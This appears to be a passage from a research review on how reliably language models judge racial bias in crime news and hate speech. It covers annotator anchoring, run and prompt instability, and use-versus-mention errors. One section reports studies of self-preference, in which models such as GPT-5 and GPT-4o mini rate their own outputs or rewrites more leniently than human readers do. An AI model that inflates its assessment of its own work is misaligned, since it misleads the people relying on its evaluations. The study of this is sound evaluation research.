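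The human labels may be skewed towards the models' scores. Kuo and colleagues had each model highlight the biased passages and justify its score so that the human evaluators could follow its reasoning. The evaluators then judged whether the model's score was valid and gave their own. Someone who does both together may anchor on the model's score, adjusting too little from it when choosing their own.

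A small shift in readers' judgements can change many majority labels. If seeing a model's score of 1 raises the share of readers who call a paragraph biased from 40% to 60%, the chance that most of a five-person panel calls it biased rises from 32% to 68%. The model's exact-match rate on paragraphs like this would more than double without any improvement in the model.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested for anchoring with 410 annotators. They assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston rather than to news. The setup was otherwise much like the one for crime news. Five Prolific workers read each text, and it was labelled with every theme that at least three of them chose. One group worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, shown as a plain list, as a list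 marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

Annotators tended strongly to follow the suggestions, and the mix of labels changed significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the reference, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The annotators didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. They also failed about as many comprehension checks as the unassisted group, so inattention doesn't obviously explain why they followed the suggestions. But annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) at first questioned an LLM's labels as too general and complained that it reacted to specific words.

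The experiment gives the likely direction of the error in the crime-news labels but not its size. Written reasons might sway readers more than a bare list of themes does, while a question about racism might make them stick to their own view. It is also unclear which model's output the readers saw, and if they saw only GPT-4o mini's scores, anchoring could explain why GPT-4o mini came first. Collecting human and model ratings separately avoids this problem. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* gave 354 Prolific readers and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same rating task on news articles, and sent each article and definition of bias to the models as an independent query.

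### When the model grades its own rewriting

Kuo and colleagues found much worse agreement when they tested whether GPT-4o mini could remove bias. They used three prompts to have the model rewrite paragraphs that had scored 1 or 2. The first prompt covers only the reporter's own wording. The second also covers biased quotations and headlines, which the model must paraphrase. The third also requires abstract language, such as replacing "used racial slurs" with "made inappropriate comments".

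GPT-4o mini and five Prolific readers then scored each rewritten paragraph. The table gives the share of paragraphs that the model and the readers each considered free of bias.

| Prompt | Moderate bias before: people | Moderate bias before: GPT-4o mini | Extreme bias before: people | Extreme bias before: GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reporter's wording | 55.2% | 84.4% | 32.1% | 74.4% |
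| 2. Quotations too | 55.4% | 84.8% | 44.2% | 72.0% |
| 3. Abstract language too | 56.4% | 90.0% | 44.8% | 86.4% |

These shares limit how often people and the model can have agreed. If the model cleared 84.4% of a set of paragraphs and people cleared 55.2%, they disagreed on at least 29.2% of them and matched on at most 70.8%. For the extreme paragraphs under the first prompt, the ceiling is 57.7%. (The two columns may not cover exactly the same paragraphs. All the model's percentages are possible with 250 paragraphs per group, but three of the human ones are not.)

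Some drop from 92.5% was to be expected because the earlier sample consisted mostly of clean paragraphs, which are easy to agree on. In the invented example, Judge A matches people on only 81% of the biased paragraphs. All three prompts reduced the average bias score, whether people or GPT-4o mini did the scoring. The two sets of scores differed on how much bias was left, which matters most to an editor deciding whether to print the paragraph.

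One possible reason is self-preference, a model's tendency to be too lenient towards its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares how often twelve newer models wrongly passed their own answers and those of unrelated models on yes/no criteria. On programming tasks, where a computer can check whether an answer meets a criterion, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as those of unrelated models. Such errors were still rare, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all the checks.

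Medical advice is a better comparison for racial bias because many of the criteria are subjective. GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to overrate its own medical answers as other models' answers, but Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, so it was less likely to overrate its own. Pombal and colleagues had no human labels for these answers and treated the majority vote of five models as correct. They found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault than on criteria that describe a merit. A question about whether a paragraph is racially biased describes a fault. They did not test GPT-4o mini, though, and the models they did test varied too much to assume that it favours its own output.

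A model may score its own text highly because the text really is better, not because the model favours itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposes subtracting a trusted reference score from the model's score for its own text. With the human labels as the reference, GPT-4o mini's excess on moderate paragraphs under the first prompt is 84.4 − 55.2 = 29.2 percentage points. But GPT-4o mini could show the same excess if it were equally lenient towards everyone's rewrites. To test for this, researchers could have a second model rewrite the same paragraphs and then have people and both models score all the versions. If GPT-4o mini's excess is larger for its own rewrites than for the second model's, it favours itself.

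Blind spots could produce the gap without any favouritism. GPT-4o mini can remove only the bias it detects. If it doesn't detect that a paragraph blames a whole neighbourhood for one man's crime, it will leave that part in and then miss it when scoring the result. A different model with the same blind spot would make the same scoring error.

The change from the second prompt to the third supports this explanation. Adding the demand for abstract language raised GPT-4o mini's clearance rate for extreme paragraphs from 72.0% to 86.4%, but raised the human rate by only 0.6 points. Replacing charged words with vague ones seems to have improved the model's scores and made almost no difference to readers' judgements. It can also make the news less informative, because a reader told only of "inappropriate comments" doesn't learn that someone shouted racial abuse.

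Chance may also account for part of the gap. GPT-4o mini might score a borderline paragraph 1 on the first reading and 0 on the second, even if the text had not changed. Scoring some unchanged paragraphs twice would measure this effect. Readers may have been too harsh. A report about a racist attack is unpleasant however carefully the reporter words it, and some readers may have given worse scores because of the subject. Comparing rewritten paragraphs with the originals in a second task could have made them more suspicious of the paragraphs that followed.

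The crime-news result is consistent with an earlier test that used trained editors. Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, had ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2 and a smaller model rewrite 50 biased sentences from American news. Two news editors and the three chatbots then graded the rewrites from 1 to 3 on five criteria. Kappa between each chatbot and the editors on whether the bias was gone ranged from −0.05 to 0.11, which is close to chance.

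The chatbots tended to give top marks for preserving the facts, but the editors found all the facts intact in only 16% of Llama 2's rewrites, 24% of GPT-4's and 38% of ChatGPT's. The grading prompt described the sentence as "debiased" by a language model, which may have encouraged generous marks. These models are now very old, and the sentences contained many kinds of bias, so the study is a precedent for the crime-news result but does little to confirm it.

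### Flagging more than people do

GPT-4o mini flagged too little in the text it had rewritten, but two studies of related tasks found that models flag too much in text that people wrote.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compared GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B with human labels for anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. Of the 1,200 comments with several human ratings, 21.7% had a majority label of "hostile", so a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the majority on 78.3%. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than that, at 77.3%, when it answered a single question about hostility. Its agreement rose to 84.4% when the prompt first asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Qwen3.5 reached 80.3% with the same two questions.

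For the larger set of 5,000 comments, kappa calculated from the study's figures is 0.54 for GPT-5.2 with two questions and 0.48 for Qwen3.5. The human annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.47, so GPT-5.2 agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. This comparison slightly favours the models, because about a quarter of the 5,000 labels were majority votes, which are easier to match than one person's opinion. Even when GPT-5.2 used two questions, the annotators confirmed only 61% of the comments it flagged.

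An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the other labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with the expert, Qwen3.5 flagged a comment that the expert did not. The expert's notes suggest two reasons. Qwen3.5 read references to immigrants into short or vague comments that contained none. It also treated support for strict immigration policy as hostility towards immigrants, where the expert saw a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation".

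The second kind of disagreement isn't clearly a model error. The guidelines given to both people and models counted demands for stricter borders and talk of deportation as negative portrayals of immigrants. Qwen3.5 may have applied this rule more literally than the expert did. A model judging news under a similar rule could flag an ordinary report of a minister's plan for border checks.

In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, Sobhy (2026) labelled French headlines by the majority vote of gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the labels are close to racial bias but not identical to it. Threat framing presents someone or something as a danger, as in a headline about migrants "invading", and us-versus-them framing sets one group against another. Two people labelled 499 of the headlines without seeing the models' labels.

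The main results suggest that the models agree with people more than people agree with each other, but comparing individual raters gives the opposite result.

| Cohen's kappa | Threat | Us versus them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the two people | 0.613 | 0.510 |
| Models' majority vote against the people's shared label | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| One model against one person, on average | 0.485 | 0.438 |

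The second row leaves out every headline on which the two people disagreed, because two people have a majority label only when they agree. This removed between 11 and 116 of the 499 headlines, depending on the type of framing, so the models didn't have to label the hardest ones. The third row is the fairer comparison because it includes all the headlines and compares individuals with individuals, as the first row does. However, it leaves out any benefit of letting three models vote.

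Even on the easier headlines, the models caught 86% of those that human raters marked as threatening, but the raters agreed with only 42% of the models' threat labels. The three models also agreed with one another on threat (0.623) more than they agreed with the raters, and taking a majority vote among the models can't remove any tendency they share.

Results were mixed in a second sample of 350 headlines, also rated by two people. On threat, one person's kappa with the models' vote was 0.664 and the other's was 0.409, compared with 0.588 between the two people. On us-versus-them framing, both people agreed more with the models (0.717 and 0.588) than with each other (0.564). This sample contained only headlines with high-confidence labels, which probably made the task easier. Still, with two human raters, the result depends a great deal on who they are.

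### Racial bias in whole articles

In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) tested an automated judge on complete news stories rather than TikTok comments or headlines. Six readers rated 11 articles by human writers, as well as versions that GPT-4o had edited or written from scratch. The scale for racial bias ran from −3 (bias against a group) to 3 (support for it). The automated judge used prompts adapted from the Media Bias Detector, a tool for rating political news. Kaeberlein and Alikhani don't name the model they used as the judge.

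The judge rated racial bias correctly in 13 of the 33 texts (an accuracy of 0.394), and its F1 score was 0.274. It gave the same rating to an article that condemned racism and sexism and one that dismissed them as "arbitrary" and fictional. Kaeberlein and Alikhani suspect that it was counting words instead of following the argument.

The result is poor, but the test was also strict. On a seven-point scale, a rating of −2 where readers gave −3 counts as a complete miss, and the study reports no measure that gives credit for close ratings. The researchers made the racial-bias prompt by replacing the examples in a prompt for political leaning, so a rubric written for racial bias might do better. The scale also mixes hostility with representation, since an article could score a 3 by quoting the people it affects. The human standard for the 33 texts is weak too, because it comes from six readers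 chosen by convenience sampling, meaning acquaintances or other people who were easy to recruit.

These errors and the rewriting results suggest that models give charged words more weight than people do. This would explain why models flag harsh but non-racist comments about immigration policy, pass rewritten paragraphs that readers still find biased, and confuse an attack on racism with a denial of it. But the studies used different models, prompts and kinds of text, and none was designed to test this explanation.

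### Have newer models closed the gap?

All six models in the crime-news test date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated it with models from 2026. The closest test of recent models on news is *BAIT*, which covers wording that triggers cognitive biases in readers, not racial bias. Without examples in the prompt, F1 for naming the biases in an article ranged from 0.45 for DeepSeek-V4 to 0.62 for Grok 4.5. With ten examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost tied for the highest score. The F1 between two human annotators was 0.745.

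Three examples weren't enough for most of the models, so a crime-news prompt with no examples may understate what a current model can do. However, the examples didn't help the models identify every bias in an article. They did so at most 13% of the time, compared with 36% when one human annotator was scored against the other. A newer judge could therefore match people fairly well on whether a story is biased and still be wrong about what is biased in it.

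## Do different models, repeated runs and reworded prompts give the same score?

If one research team scores a newspaper's archive with GPT-4o mini and another uses a model that matches human readers equally well, the two teams could still flag different paragraphs. A team may also get different scores if it runs the same model again or rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

Researchers measure each kind of inconsistency by holding everything else fixed. To compare models, they calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels, for each pair of models on the same texts. To test the wording, they calculate Cohen's kappa between the labels one model gives under two versions of the prompt. To test repeated runs, they give one model the same prompt and text several times and measure how well its answers agree, for example with Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss'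 kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of labels.

Scores need to be compared across models, runs and prompts even when they closely match human judgments. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B each matched the human majority on 92.5% of the crime-news paragraphs and differed from it on 7.5%. The two models could therefore disagree with each other on from 0% of paragraphs, if they made the same mistakes, to 15%, if they never made a mistake on the same paragraph.

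In the invented counts for Judges A and B, which reproduce the two models' published figures, Judge A flags 169 of 1,000 paragraphs and Judge B flags 105. The judges must therefore differ on at least 64 paragraphs, and B leaves out more than a third of A's flags. If they differed on 15% of the paragraphs, they would share only 62 flags.

Kuo and colleagues compare each model with people but not with the other models, and they report no repeated runs. They could have compared the models without extra calls, because all six had already scored the selected articles.

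### Running the same judge again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, three times each, at temperature 1, which allows a lot of randomness. The median agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was still 0.91. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on how the researchers set up the task.

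Judges can be much less stable on other tasks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge the same chatbot conversations three times. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 graded summaries, they were consistent about coherence but not about fluency. A model's stability on one task is a poor guide to its stability on another, so researchers need to repeat runs with their own racial-bias rubric.

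Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate 47 American and German news outlets for political bias and credibility, repeating every query ten times at temperature zero. On average, 97.9% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers matched its most common answer to the same query. The figure was 95.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 87.2% for GPT-OSS 120B. A likely cause of the variation is small rounding differences in the computers that run the model, which can change the word it picks when two are almost equally likely.

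Random changes in individual scores partly cancel out in an average. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as its judge and scored 200 items per task ten times. The averages were steady enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

### Changing the model

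Switching models usually changes the results more than rerunning the same model. Averaged over all the task setups that Reiter and colleagues tried, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%. A campaign group that switched between them could report that hate speech had doubled or halved, even though the tweets were the same.

*CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) compared three judges of bias in chatbot answers about social groups, including racial and religious ones. One judge was Granite Guardian, a model that IBM built to detect risky text. The other two were Llama 3.3 70B with different prompts. The first prompt asked whether the answer was biased, and the second asked how the answer related to a particular biased opinion, for example by agreeing with it or rejecting it. The chance figures in the table are calculated from the published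 agreement and kappa.

| Judges compared | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite and Llama (bias prompt) | 67% | 61% | 0.16 |
| Granite and Llama (opinion prompt) | 70% | 66% | 0.13 |
| Llama with each of the two prompts | 79% | 55% | 0.53 |

Granite's raw agreement with Llama was fairly high, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was low because most of the answers were unbiased. Its average kappa with four human annotators was even lower, at 0.10. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that Granite struggled because it was trained on shorter answers, while these were long and sometimes acknowledged a bias before rejecting it. A news article that quotes a racist claim and then refutes it has a similar structure.

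In one set of answers, Llama with the bias prompt flagged offensive language that wasn't necessarily directed at the group in question. When the opinion prompt led to a different verdict on this set, the majority of the human annotators agreed with that verdict 83% of the time.

Models also differ in whether they score a sentence as hateful just because it contains a slur. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups. Some sentences were positive apart from a slur, like "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998 out of 1, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave them between 0.018 and 0.142.

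Some of the seven systems' scores are measures of confidence that a text is hateful, while others are ratings of the text itself, so the fairest comparison is between the four general models, which received the same prompt. Their average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.569 for GPT-4o to 0.797 for Mistral Large. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which may have distorted its average. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left out a definition of hate speech, so a rubric that specifies whether a slur always counts would probably narrow these gaps.

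An LLM judge can disagree just as sharply with a simpler automatic method. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) used a program to flag possible bias in machine translations. It flagged a translation if it added sensitive words or names that were not in a human translation, or left out sensitive words that were, and also differed enough from the human version in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the flags and confirmed only 9 of the 66 for racial bias (14%), compared with 46% to 67% in the other categories with more than 20 flags.

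Gemini may have been right to reject most of the racial flags. People checked a sample of 1,439 translations from all categories. Where Gemini had rejected the program's flag, they agreed in 280 of 294 cases that there was no bias. Where it had confirmed the flag, they found bias in only 299 of 851 cases, so two automatic methods can agree on a flag and both be wrong. If the racial cases resemble the rest, nearly all of the 57 flags Gemini rejected were false alarms, and so were about six of the nine it confirmed.

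### Changing the prompt or the text

Reiter and colleagues set up the same labelling task in 12 ways, without changing the definitions or instructions. The models labelled tweets one at a time or in batches of six. They answered the questions on hate speech and offensive language separately or together, in either order, and with or without stating their confidence. All of these are reasonable choices, but the median kappa between two setups with the same model was 0.76, compared with 0.91 between repeated runs. Agreement with the human majority was lower, at 0.54.

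Labelling tweets in batches lowered the share labelled as offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for every model. Across all 84 combinations of model and setup, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Reiter and colleagues also calculated how much these choices add to the margin of error. For offensive language, the usual 95% margin, which covers only chance differences in which tweets were sampled, was ±1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs raised it to ±1.6, adding the setups raised it to ±11.1, and adding the choice of model raised it to ±12.8. For hate speech, the full margin was ±17.7 points. People's labels also depend on how researchers set up the task, but less than the models' labels do. The standard deviation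 of the share of tweets labelled was about 3 percentage points across five versions of the task for people and 5.6 to 5.7 points across the models' 12 setups.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked models to rate news outlets, using two phrasings of the request in both English and German, for a total of 22,560 queries. Phrasing and language had at most small effects on consistency and almost none on accuracy. But the models rated each outlet from its name alone. GPT-OSS and Llama sometimes mentioned websites that publish outlet ratings, so they may have been recalling those ratings. A model that scores an unfamiliar paragraph has no published rating to recall, so the wording of the rubric could matter more.

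Giving the model a role can also change the result. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) had four small models label hate speech while acting as different personality types. The labels changed with the personality, especially for Qwen2.5-7B. Those roles were artificial, but researchers who begin a prompt with "You are an experienced editor" should check whether removing that line changes the results.

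To test the effect of wording, researchers need several versions of the prompt with the same meaning. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used at least five per task. It had OpenAI's o3 model write the extra versions, with instructions to preserve the task and add no new information. Someone should still read these versions, because changing "racial" to "ethnic" could alter which groups count. Changes to the order or names of the score levels also need checking.

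Researchers can use these rewordings to judge the effect of a new definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) changes only the definition in a prompt and compares the resulting change in labels with a "paraphrase floor", the change that rewording alone produces. If a new definition of racial bias changes 9% of a judge's labels and rewording the old one changes 7%, most of the 9% could be due to the new wording rather than the new meaning.

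Typos in the text can also change the verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* with 3,822 chatbot answers to leading questions, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The judge decided whether each answer pointed to one of the two people or to neither. The researchers then added typos to roughly a quarter of the words and ran the judge again.

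| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Changed from neither to one person | Changed from one person to neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

Typos often led the two weakest judges to find support for one person where they had found none, but rarely the reverse. Ryu and colleagues call this fabricated bias, which is a little too strong because they didn't check whether the judge picked the person the stereotype would suggest. When they combined typos with slang and missing punctuation, such changes were most common on questions about religion, with 102 cases across the four judges, compared with 67 for ethnicity and 39 for gender.

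Published news has few typos, but scans of old newspapers and automatic transcripts of broadcasts can have many. If scanning errors also raise a weak judge's bias scores, older coverage could look more biased than it was. Researchers can test for this by adding similar errors to clean articles and scoring them again.

### What the usual remedies can fix

Setting the temperature to zero mainly reduces run-to-run variation, which was the smallest source of uncertainty that Reiter and colleagues added to the margin of error. It can also make a borderline score look certain. If a judge gives a paragraph a 1 in six of ten runs at temperature 1 and a 0 in the other four, it will probably give a 1 every time at temperature zero.

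Repeating the runs and averaging the scores keeps this information and reduces the effect of chance. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for single scores and 0.937 for averages of five. A standard formula gives the same result, where *r* is the reliability of one run and *k* is the number of runs:

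reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937

This means that two five-run averages from the same model should agree closely, but both could be wrong. If a judge always treats support for border checks as racist, averaging a hundred runs won't remove the mistake. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. The judge's stated confidence has the same weakness, as Reiter and colleagues found that it followed agreement between runs more closely than agreement with people.

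A panel of different models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes, but models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. If *c* is that correlation and *k* is the number of judges, the number of independent votes the panel is worth is:

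effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391), and the six crime-news models to about 2.0. The models' errors could be more strongly correlated than this because the models come from only three companies, or less strongly because the task is different.

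The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with ten open models, which together provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

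Panels are more useful for deciding which paragraphs people should read. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority vote was right about 63% of the time. A team with limited time could therefore have people read the paragraphs its models disagree on. People also need to read a random sample of the paragraphs the models agree on, because Kohli's models were unanimously wrong on 29 items.

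## What does the judge react to besides bias?

Some of a judge's errors go in the same direction every time, so averaging repeated runs doesn't remove them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of unbiased paragraphs that mention Muslims and 1% of other unbiased paragraphs. A newspaper that often covers its local mosque will then look more biased than one that never does, even if both report fairly. Errors like this could come from a story's subject, its quotations, the names and dialect of the people in it, or the name of the news outlet.

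### Reports on sensitive subjects

*Decoding News Bias*, which used GPT-4o mini to label articles for seven kinds of bias, lists several plain reports that the model wrongly flagged. One report on drownings in India mentioned that most of the victims had been bathing in a river on Sarva Pitru Amavasya, a day of Hindu ritual. GPT-4o mini labeled it religiously biased, although the festival only explained why people were in the water. It gave the same label to a report on a bomb threat against railway stations and religious sites. It also found political bias in a report that a former Indian vice president's office had denied discussing politics with a state governor, and regional bias in a report that Texas State might leave its college sports league.

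The study attributes these errors to keywords such as "religious ritual". This is plausible but untested. A simple check would have been to delete the festival from the drowning report and label it again. The racial labels seemed mostly correct, but the study doesn't report how many articles people reviewed. Racial bias was also one of the rarer labels, so there were fewer chances to find mistakes.

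Mentions of race can also cause false positives in hate-speech detection, a similar task. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reports that models labelled harmless text as hateful when it involved sensitive groups and topics, as in the news-style sentence "vandals target black women Maryland home". The models did not show this oversensitivity on another collection, whose harmless sentences included one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century. Naming a group may therefore cause false positives mainly when the text also describes something unpleasant. In crime news, nearly every paragraph that names a group also describes something unpleasant.

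Offensive words explain only part of the problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o online comments that people had labelled as harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly called toxic contained no offensive words. (Comments without such words were over five times as common in the data, so a comment with one was still much more likely to draw a false flag.)

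Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the subject directly by putting an opening such as "In a discussion about politics" before 5,000 harmless comments and comparing the results with those for a neutral opening. Mentioning politics raised the share of comments falsely flagged by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are small effects in old models, and the experiment didn't include race as a subject. In a separate, less direct analysis, false flags were more weakly linked to racial topics than to political ones.

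Kuo and colleagues report spikes in biased American crime coverage around major protests, which the judge's sensitivity to subject matter might still partly explain. In stories about crime in Missouri, the share of paragraphs with biased language rose from 1.6% in 2013 to 7.7% in 2014, the year of the Ferguson protests over the death of Michael Brown. Reporters may have written less fairly that year. They may also have quoted more racist remarks, or the judge may have reacted to a subject that involves race, police and violence.

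The number of articles about Minnesota with biased language rose from 9 in 2019 to 32 in 2020, when George Floyd was killed, probably just because national outlets published more about the state. The share of biased paragraphs fell slightly, from 3.6% to 3.3%.

Researchers could test the Missouri result by having people label two random samples of paragraphs for racial bias, one from the protest coverage and one from ordinary crime reports. If the judge flags a larger share of the paragraphs that people labeled unbiased in the protest sample than in the crime sample, some of the spike comes from the judge's errors.

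### Quoting a racist remark and making one

A report that quotes a racist remark to expose it contains the same words as the remark, but it mentions them rather than using them. Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", and mentioning it, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters".

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell using a statement from mentioning it. They paired hateful statements with replies by human experts, such as one explaining that the "charge that Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. When asked whether the replies were hateful, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of them. In a larger set that also included replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in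 which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the others.

Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to wrongly flag replies to hate speech, although they ought to help. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 7 replies with quotation marks (28.6%) and 6 of the 83 without them (7.2%). These counts are so small that the comparison is very weak. The difference may also reflect the quoted words themselves, because people tend to quote the harshest language exactly.

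The error rate also varied with the group that the reply defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies about Jewish people, 9% about people of colour, 5% about Muslims and under 1% about migrants. If a model that judges news has a similar pattern, it will wrongly flag a newspaper that reports on antisemitism more often than one that reports on hostility to migrants.

Gligorić and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt, with the following results for GPT-4:

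| Addition to the prompt | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Definition of use and mention | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full version removed more than four-fifths of the false flags and missed only a few more hateful statements. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but the addition takes little effort and is worth trying in a news rubric.

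More recent work on antisemitism also found that it helps to ask what the writer is doing with the words. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models by having them apply a widely adopted written definition to 11,315 tweets. The models mislabelled quoted text and news-style reports, and they flagged a typo for "likes" because it spelled a slur.

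Patel and colleagues then wrote a five-step prompt and removed one step at a time to see which mattered. Three steps helped all the models tested. These steps had the model consider hidden tones and sources (such as sarcasm, criticism, quotation and news reporting), whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and the writer's overall stance towards Jewish people. Removing the step that compared the tweet with the definition may have improved the results for most models. With the full prompt, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 score of 0.66, up from 0.57 with only the definition and its examples, but it still made many errors.

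Instructions help less when the text doesn't show who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes use among themselves with pride. No system reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language from Black communities. Adding definitions changed the models' reasons more than their decisions. News stories are easier in this respect because a reporter normally names the speaker, but a judge that receives a single paragraph may not see the name if it appeared in the previous one.

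### Should a quotation count as bias?

When Kuo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the news, they treated racist quotations as bias because the tool is meant for readers who are sensitive to biased language from any source. Someone who has been called a slur many times may care little that it appears inside quotation marks. The model had to describe these remarks without the biased words, since changing words inside quotation marks would misquote the speaker.

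However, this kind of rewriting can hide what happened. Given the invented sentence "The man shouted 'Go back to Africa' and punched the driver," the strictest of the three rewriting prompts would produce something like "The man made inappropriate comments and punched the driver." This removes the only evidence that the attack was racist. A Black driver in the same city has good reason to want that information, even though the rewrite is meant to protect readers like him.

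A milder prompt avoids much of this loss by permitting descriptions such as "anti-Muslim content", which omit the exact words but still identify the target. Readers rated how similar each rewritten paragraph was to its original on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 0.71 for the milder prompt, 0.64 for the strictest, and 0.63 for the prompt that covered only the reporter's own wording. By this measure, paraphrasing the quotations as well did not make the paragraphs less similar to the originals. However, a paragraph could easily be rated as similar even if it had lost one important fact. Alternatively, a browser extension could keep the original text and hide the quotation until the reader clicks on it.

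A quotation should not count against the newspaper just because a reader would rather not see a word in it. Readers often complain about such quotations when the speaker is a politician.

### Names and dialect

A judge may also react to clues about who is speaking or who the text is about. Törnberg tested this between January and March 2026 with 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

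The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg varied only the first name, using names associated with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The models then answered 39 yes/no questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or a good hire. This produced 4,009,521 judgements. The result for each question is the share of "yes" answers for a minority name minus the share for a white name.

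The second experiment, with 144,402 judgements, varied the dialect. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. The AAVE versions had the same content but used features such as "ain't" and double negatives.

| Cue | Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
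| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arab name | Hireable? | +0.076 | 19 of 19 |
| Black name | Self-disciplined? | −0.060 | 18 of 19 |
| Asian name | Intelligent? | +0.043 | 17 of 19 |
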